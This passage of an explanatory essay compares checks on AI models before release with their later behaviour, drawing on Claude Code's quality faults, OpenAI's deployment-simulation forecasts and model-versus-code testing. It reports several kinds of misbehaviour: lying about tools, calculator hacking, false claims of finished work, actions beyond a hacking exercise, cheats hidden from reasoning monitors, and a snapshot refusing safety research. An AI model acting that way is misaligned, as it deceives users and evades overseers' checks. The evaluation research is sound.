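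Those thresholds apply when the normal pass rate is known, but a developer comparing two versions has to estimate both rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57%, the developer would need about 4,200 independent tasks for each version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number, because some tasks are hard for both.

A bigger fault can show up sooner. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, said in an online discussion of daily test results that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January 2026 and removed it on 28 January. In the same discussion, a co-creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, because scores from a single run of 50 tasks vary widely by chance.

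### What users and outsiders measured

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so people described different symptoms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that company executives initially attributed the problems to changes meant to reduce delays and token use. The executives said the public changelog had covered those changes.

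Some users collected much better evidence than general impressions. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away, which is consistent with both lower effort and lost reasoning. Laurenzo also reported less reasoning, but that is harder for outsiders to judge. Cherny, posting as bcherny, told a user who had done a detailed analysis that one change hid the reasoning without reducing it.

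The numbers in the press are less convincing. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. His team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan doesn't explain how they combined these into one figure. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. That difference is little evidence of a sudden decline.

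### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes faults in the systems that run Claude. Anthropic was serving the model on three types of hardware and aimed to give users the same quality on each.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began wrongly sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

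On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers started giving high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

The last fault was in the code that picks each next token (a word or part of a word). Claude calculates a probability for every candidate token, then draws one at random from the more likely ones. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely candidates, and under some conditions it dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault. In August, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

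Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and give the change to a small "canary" group first. The company admitted that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August to a routing change made that day. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

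The repairs were also hard to confirm. On 9 September, Anthropic reported two faults as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later, it found that one of them also affected Opus 3.

### How a fault can hide in an average

Suppose misrouted requests succeed 40% of the time and correctly routed ones 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, and the 50-task tracker would need a month to detect a drop of about that size. A test on correctly configured servers would show no drop.

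Users are more likely to be affected than these averages suggest, because they send many messages. If 1% of messages were misrouted at random, about 30% of people who sent 36 messages would have at least one misrouted. During the routing fault, about 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The misrouted messages were concentrated among some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Some people therefore got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

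Test results could also depend on which service the tester used. The routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud, so someone who tested Sonnet 4 there could have correctly reported good results that did not apply to people using Anthropic's own service.

Another reason Anthropic gave for the weak test results is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a fault adds a 2% chance of a mistake to each step of a 20-step task, and Claude repairs 90% of these mistakes. About a third of tasks would then contain an extra mistake, but only about 4% would fail because of one. A benchmark that grades just the finished work would record only those failures. A user watching Claude work would also see many of the repaired mistakes and have to wait while Claude fixed them.

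Jason Clinton of Anthropic had earlier answered complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software, so there was nowhere for "drift" to occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). That reasoning is sound only while both conditions hold. In 2025 the servers no longer all ran the same setup, and in 2026 the changes were in the harness, which Clinton's answer hadn't covered.

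### What carries over to safety tests

A safety test also covers only one combination of weights, instructions, settings and surrounding software. Anthropic's released models, for example, run with classifiers, separate programs that check the text going into the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They do this to learn what the model can do without protection, so their results don't directly measure the risk from the protected version.

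An accidental difference would be more worrying. If a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests to servers without classifiers, tests on the other servers would still pass. The postmortems describe no such fault, but Anthropic is building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so it evidently considers such mistakes possible. Differences between a test environment and real use can also distort forecasts of misbehaviour, as OpenAI found with its GPT-5 models.

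Anthropic credited user reports with helping it find the causes of the quality problems in both years. Programmers report bad code because they want it fixed. User reports would be less help with a safety fault, because someone who gets a model's help with an attack has a strong reason not to report it.

### What Anthropic promised, and what happened next

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working server from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the systems users reach. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy, and added a test for unexpected characters.

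A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely on more evaluations instead. The criticism seems fair for the code that picks tokens. A unit test can check directly that the code never drops the most likely token, without waiting for the error to lower a benchmark score. The test would have needed to run under many conditions because the fault was intermittent.

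In 2026 Anthropic could immediately rule out its servers as the cause of the new complaints, which may be a sign that the monitoring had improved. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting, this time because of faults in the harness. The company then promised to:

- have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code
- run a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and measure the effect of each line
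- test for longer, and release gradually, any change that might make Claude less capable
- improve its AI code-review tool
- explain product decisions more fully in public.

InfoQ reports one user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may have removed those limits and kept other requests for brevity.

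A change to Claude Code on 1 July tested the promises more clearly. In version 2.1.198, if Claude asked the user a question and nobody answered within 60 seconds, Claude carried on using its own judgement. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, reports that the release notes didn't mention the change. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed it in version 2.1.200 on 3 July. Claude did most of the research for Alders's account, but Alders had also seen the new behaviour first-hand.

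This change is closer to a safety problem than the April faults, because it removed a point at which a person could stop or redirect the model. A coding benchmark would be unlikely to reveal it, and might even give a higher score to a tool that continues by itself, since nobody is there to answer questions. Anthropic had promised longer testing only for changes that might make Claude less capable, which arguably didn't include this one, but leaving it out of the release notes is hard to reconcile with the promise to explain decisions.

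Frequent releases make longer testing difficult. Claude Code went from version 2.1.116 on 20 April to 2.1.200 on 3 July, an average of about eight version numbers a week. If Anthropic tests a change for a week before releasing it, the rest of the tool may change several times during the test. Users can now check more for themselves. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251 added a display of how often a session's cache fails, which would have given them an early sign of the caching bug.

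## Forecasting misbehaviour before four GPT-5 releases

OpenAI and Anthropic learned about the faults in GPT-4o and Claude mostly from complaints, and neither company had published an estimate of how often such faults would occur. A developer can test its evaluations more directly by writing down how often it expects a new model to misbehave, then counting how often it does after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in the closest AI counterpart to the research on builds and later defects. Their forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but the one for emotional reliance was three times too low. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

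### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation puts a new model into conversations that people really had with an earlier one. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2, the researchers:

1. took a random sample of users' messages from real GPT-5.2 conversations
2. kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply
3. had GPT-5.4 write the next reply
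4. ran an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't yet on their list
5. fixed the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, and had another model grade the replies
6. recorded the share of replies marked for each kind as the forecast
7. graded GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way after its release, and compared the rates.

Suppose somebody asked GPT-5.2 for today's exchange rate, and it replied that its search had failed. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 gets the same question. If it invents a rate and claims to have looked it up, the grader marks the reply as lying about tools. The forecast is the share of replies marked this way, for example 200 per 100,000.

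The main advantage of simulated conversations is that nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble, because users have already supplied them. GPT-5.2 also rarely classified these conversations as tests, at about the same rate as real ones, whereas it nearly always recognised conventional tests.

Each simulation covers only one reply, so the user never reacts to the new model. That could matter for emotional reliance, where a model's earlier replies affect what the user says next. However, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

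### The conversations, the graders and the timing

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers compared forecasts with real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

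Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as a model claiming to be working in the background when it isn't.

The researchers left out users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They also left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore describe ordinary chat, and a company that builds its own product on GPT-5.4 could see quite different rates of misbehaviour.

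GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies before and after release. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all harassment, a forecast of 30 per 100,000 can match a measured rate of 30 while the true rate is 60. A good match therefore shows only that the simulation can predict what OpenAI's grader will mark. Outsiders can't check whether the grader is right, because the conversations are private.

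The team publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. The paper describes this as before the release, but OpenAI's release notes date the release to 5 March, so the order may depend on the time zone. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The main results use these April forecasts, which the team made well after users had the model.

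After seeing the outcomes, the team found mistakes in both of the simple methods it used for comparison. It corrected them, even though each correction made the simulation look worse.

### Predicting the direction of change

One of those simpler methods uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reuses them on each new model, much as a software team reruns tests for old bugs. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories.

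Over three releases, the nine categories give 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts comes from only five of the 13 cases, in which it was right and they were wrong. The reverse never happened. But three of those five cases concern extremism. None of the models had given an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts could only predict no change. Extremism is also very rare in real use. GPT-5.1's rate was 2.0 per 100,000, or about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

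Developers deciding what to fix before a launch need to know which categories will get worse. But a test could also have scored well without telling the categories apart, because in 10 of the 13 cases the rate moved in the more common direction for that release. Apart from extremism, the difficult prompts predicted increases in every category for GPT-5.1 and decreases in every category for GPT-5.2, so they may have measured little more than whether a model was generally better or worse. The simulation also predicted decreases in every category for GPT-5.2, and missed a 1.7-fold rise in sexual content. But it correctly predicted that GPT-5.1 would help less often with both violent and non-violent wrongdoing, although most of the large changes for that release were increases.

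The difficult prompts predicted actual rates less accurately than the simulation did. To convert test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to the results of three earlier models, which is very few data points. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line for that category predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

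The simulation came closer in six of the nine categories. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the team doesn't treat this as confirmation because they corrected the calculation after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered in March, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

### A correlation of 0.91

The Pearson correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three models), measured on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. Similarly, last year's temperatures are enough to rank the world's cities accurately by heat, but not to predict whether this summer will be warmer.

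GPT-5.4's real rates ranged across categories from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, a 146-fold difference, but the median category's rate changed by a factor of only about 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's rates would therefore have been a good forecast of GPT-5.4's. Calculated from the published rates, their correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation.

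The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
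| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

A better test is how well the forecast changes correlate with the real ones. On the same logarithmic scale, the correlation is 0.39 across all 20 categories, but about 0.73 when one category, calculator hacking, is excluded. Even 0.73 may be too high, because both changes are calculated from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, so an error in that rate shifts both in the same direction.

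The simulation therefore does predict change to some extent. It forecast that lying about tools would triple, and it did.

### The assumption that nothing changes

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour more accurately than simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It didn't (p = 0.66), and neither did the forecasts registered in March (p = 0.64).

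The test scores a forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast p and a real rate k, the score per reply is −[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)], and lower is better. Errors in forecasting common misbehaviour worsen the score far more than similar errors for rare misbehaviour. The simulation underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and extremism by a factor of 3.5, but the first error worsens the score about 40 times as much.

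As a result, a few categories decide the outcome. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Excluding the category for fabricated facts would have put it ahead, and there is some reason to distrust that category, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its grader is less precise there. But excluding a category after seeing the result is a poor way to defend a hypothesis. Excluding lying about tools, the category where the simulation did best, would have more than doubled the average gap by which it lost.

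Typical errors lead to much the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 overall. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median factor of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for assuming that rates would not change.

Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that large changes matter most for safety. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on large changes favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly there. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

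The developer does know the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates in eight categories that differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those categories and in the opposite direction in three. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be much higher or lower, but a team that acted on every predicted rise or fall would have made some serious mistakes.

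Harassment was one of the three, and its results suggest that comparing one simulation with another would partly fix the problem. The simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4, so the simulation was too low by about a third or more both times. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate wrongly suggests a large fall. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise. For this reason, OpenAI compares simulations with simulations in its later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

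The no-change assumption predicted well, which also fits the GitHub results, where past bugs predicted new ones better than failed builds did. For both software and models, a new test has to add information that the previous record lacks, which is harder than correlating with the outcome.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as though it had done a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and treats it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

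The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from an actual rate of 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and more than three times the rate for GPT-5.2. Anyone relying on the forecast would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had almost eliminated the problem.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have exposed this behaviour before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

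For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. Misbehaviour at that rate would be expected to appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that the audit reliably notices anything that occurs at least ten times.

### Where the errors came from

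A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on real conversations people had had with it.

Suppose the original forecast for some behaviour was 10 per 100,000, the repeated simulation gives 20, and the real rate is 16. Using old conversations made the estimate too low by a factor of 2, and the artificial conditions made it too high by a factor of 1.25. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6.

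For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from artificial conditions in the simulation. Under perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a mismatch it has since fixed. The Claude faults show how much such differences can matter.

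OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't control what users will ask. That seems right for the releases in the study, which came out within seven months of one another. It is less reassuring for a model with new tools, because users may start conversations that nobody had with the previous model. OpenAI also admits that even occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real or caused by the simulation.

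### Rates that change within a release

The researchers also tracked misbehaviour week by week. In the median category, the rate varied more within a release than it changed from one release to the next. The largest changes, however, came between releases. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data covered only two weeks.

A model's misbehaviour rate therefore changes over time. Users change what they ask, perhaps because of school terms or the news, and OpenAI changes the system prompt. The study can't separate these causes. GPT-5.4's "real" rate is its rate from 12 to 26 March 2026, so a forecast that matched it could have been wrong by May.

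This also helps explain why a forecast of no change is hard to improve on. If ordinary weekly variation is as large as the effect of a typical new release, even a perfect simulation of the model will often produce forecasts that are noticeably wrong.

One practical answer is to use the newest conversations available. The study's GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4 came out, and the researchers now think a shorter, more recent period might have worked better.

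### Simulating coding agents

A model can usually regenerate a chat reply from the conversation alone. But a coding agent may open files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times, and each step depends on what happened before. Letting an untested model act on live systems would risk the damage the forecast is meant to prevent.

The team instead had a second model play the part of the tools. If the agent asked to read a file or run a command, this model wrote a plausible response. To make the responses realistic, the team gave it:

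- the original session, so that the same request could get the same response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a collection of past requests and responses
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

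When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on sessions originally handled by GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. This is stronger evidence for the simulation than its ability to fool a judge, because a judge might overlook the details that cause an agent to misbehave. But it shows only that the simulation can reproduce a known model's behaviour on its own sessions, which is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

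### Public conversations as a substitute

Academics and governments can't use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether these groups could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT.

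Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use. The correlation was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in the rate of a problem.

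Lasting differences between categories can produce much of the 0.65 correlation, as with the 0.91. To avoid this problem, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category by their WildChat rates and by their real rates, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 between the two rankings. In the main study, WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public conversations therefore carry some information about differences between models, but not a great deal.

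Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few extreme ratios may account for the 37. Larger errors in the six categories are still to be expected, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

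Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, because AI companies seldom publish it. Without it, a grader can't easily tell whether the model knew that a claim was false. Yet hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, about threefold.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They ran 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for dangerous behaviour such as deception or undermining human oversight.

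The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973, and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, since one method uses short, everyday chats and the other uses deliberate traps.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

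The second explanation seems safer to assume. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, so part of the agreement may reflect the models' ages. Also, neither ranking was checked against real use at the other companies. At Ericsson, two rounds of testing agreed closely even when they poorly predicted the faults found at the next stage.

An OpenAI judge might also favour other OpenAI models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the grading with a different judge, o3, and got nearly the same order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the similar result doesn't rule out a shared preference.

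### Forecasts in later system cards

If OpenAI publishes forecasts with every model and later reports the outcomes, readers will eventually have a record to judge. It has published more forecasts but has been slower to report their outcomes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) used GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. For example, it forecast an increase in fabricated facts but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms.

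The GPT-5.6 card, published on 9 July, should have included a check of those forecasts, but OpenAI says there that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promises to make such checks possible in future. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Most of that drop presumably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment. Improving the simulation was sensible, but OpenAI could have kept the GPT-5.5 forecasts testable by also running the old version.

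For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and falls of roughly 40% in bad mental health responses and about 30% in false claims of finished work. The simulation produced no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for testing many categories, so about two in 20 would show a significant change even if nothing had changed.

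The card also reports how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

The forecast that came closest to being confirmed was about coding inside OpenAI. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size. But some of the simulated sessions came from staff who were already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation and the monitoring therefore covered some of the same early use, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the forecast had been made beforehand.

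OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has another forecast for internal coding. In 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is very unlikely to be chance, but GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often, and its reasoning more often showed signs that it suspected a test. The card's safety and alignment sections don't report how the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 turned out. As of that card, GPT-5.4 still seems to be the only model for which OpenAI has published both the real rates in ChatGPT and numerical forecasts made without seeing them.

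## Where evaluating a model differs from testing code

OpenAI's forecasts and the GitHub studies both compare the results of checks before release with what happened afterwards, but the checks differ. A test of ordinary code usually has one right answer and gives the same result every time. An evaluation of a model usually produces a rate, such as 12 unsafe answers in 1,000, and often depends on someone's judgement of what is unsafe.

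| | Testing code | Evaluating a model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | Usually an exact expected result | Often the judgement of a person or another model |
| Repeatability | Usually the same result every time | Answers vary, so the result is a rate |
| Range of inputs | Too many to try, but programmers can often group them | Any conversation or task, with no dependable groups |
| Location of a fault | Usually particular lines | Usually no identifiable place in the weights |
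| Effect of a repair | Usually removes the fault | May remove the fault or only its visible sign |
| Reaction to the test | Almost never any | The model may recognise the test and behave differently |

Several of these differences are smaller than the table suggests, because tests of code are also unreliable and incomplete. The largest differences are that repairing a model does not have the same effect as repairing code, and that a model may react to the test.

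### Right answers and repeatable results

A programmer can state in advance that a price of 100 with 20% tax must come to 120. Nobody can write down a single right reply to someone who asks whether to quit their job, so developers instead give a grader written instructions for judging the reply.

Scores in borderline cases depend on the grader. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, its first model with freely downloadable weights. In 320 simulated runs, Beam had a chance to weaken some control over itself, such as an assessment that decided whether it stayed in use. A judge model scored each run from 1 to 10, and Reflection counted 7 or more as a violation. In one kind of violation, Beam read a protected answer key after working out its own answers, and the key didn't change what it submitted. Another judge could reasonably have scored that differently.

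But many evaluations of what a model can do have exact answers. In Reflection's hacking tests, Beam had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the platform checked that it was exactly right. Some code also can't be checked against an exact answer, since engineers who test a weather simulation don't know the correct forecast beforehand. So the lack of an exact answer is mainly a problem when testing a model's conduct rather than its ability.

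A more basic difference is that a model's answers vary between runs by design, whereas engineers treat a flaky test as something to fix. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who did one run would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions. With five independent runs, the chance would still have been 31%.

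### Untested inputs and hard-to-find faults

Programmers can often group inputs that the code treats alike. If a program charges the adult price from the age of 18, tests at 17, 18 and 40 cover most of what could go wrong, because the code handles 40 and 41 the same way. A model, however, may treat two similar requests differently.

A sample of real conversations covers common requests well but can easily miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. This requires some idea of which conversations those are, and it wouldn't help with a danger that appears only when the model gets new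 tools. Heavily used software has rare failures too, which is one reason Meta scores the risk of each code change as well as testing it.

Faults are usually harder to locate in a model than in code. Developers can rarely say which of a model's billions of weights make it flatter people. But the weights aren't always the cause. They weren't behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026, and Anthropic could reverse the changes that were, much as a software team would.

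### When a repair removes only the sign

When a programmer fixes a program that crashes on being given empty text, that crash normally stops, and a colleague can read the changed lines to see why. If a model cheats on programming tasks, its developer may train it further and reward answers in which a monitor finds no cheating. The model can earn that reward by not cheating, or by cheating without writing anything the monitor recognises.

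Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that had the second outcome. The run, which wasn't part of any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words to do with cheating became 61% less frequent, but solution features that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

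If the model cheated 100 times at the start, the 26% rise means it cheated 126 times at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent cheats | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while the cheating got worse. A developer who instead read all the reasoning, looking for admissions of cheating, would have missed about a ninth of the cheats at the start and more than a third at the end.

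Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the pressure caused the drop. But these were small runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-size production model.

A model's written reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty for admitting to cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models in settings where they could game the tests. In runs with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This is likely because the original models' reasoning described honest work, so the penalty favoured keeping that wording even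 as the reward for cheating changed what the models did.

Programmers can also hide a fault without fixing it, by silencing an error message, writing a special case for the one input that a test uses, or switching the test off, as one GitHub project did after 423 days of broken builds. A reviewer can find all of these in the changed lines of code. Further training of a model leaves no readable list of changes, so a developer needs a second check that the training didn't use. Google noticed the silent cheating because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning.

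### The missing record of rejected candidates

The closest AI counterpart to a CI failure record would be a list of candidate models that failed an evaluation before release, with what the developer did about each. A candidate that the developer trained further and then released would correspond to a hard failure, and one it released without a fix would correspond to a soft failure.

Developers seldom publish such lists. The public knows of the GPT-4o versions HH and GG mainly because reporters interviewed OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has given a summary for its Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, according to Anthropic, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved" but added that reckless and deceptive behaviour didn't seem to be completely gone.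 This sounds like a hard failure followed by a mostly successful repair. Outsiders would need to know how many versions failed, how often, and how the released model compared on the same tests to check that.

Outside testers sometimes get access to a model version before its public release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot often refused to engage with safety research.

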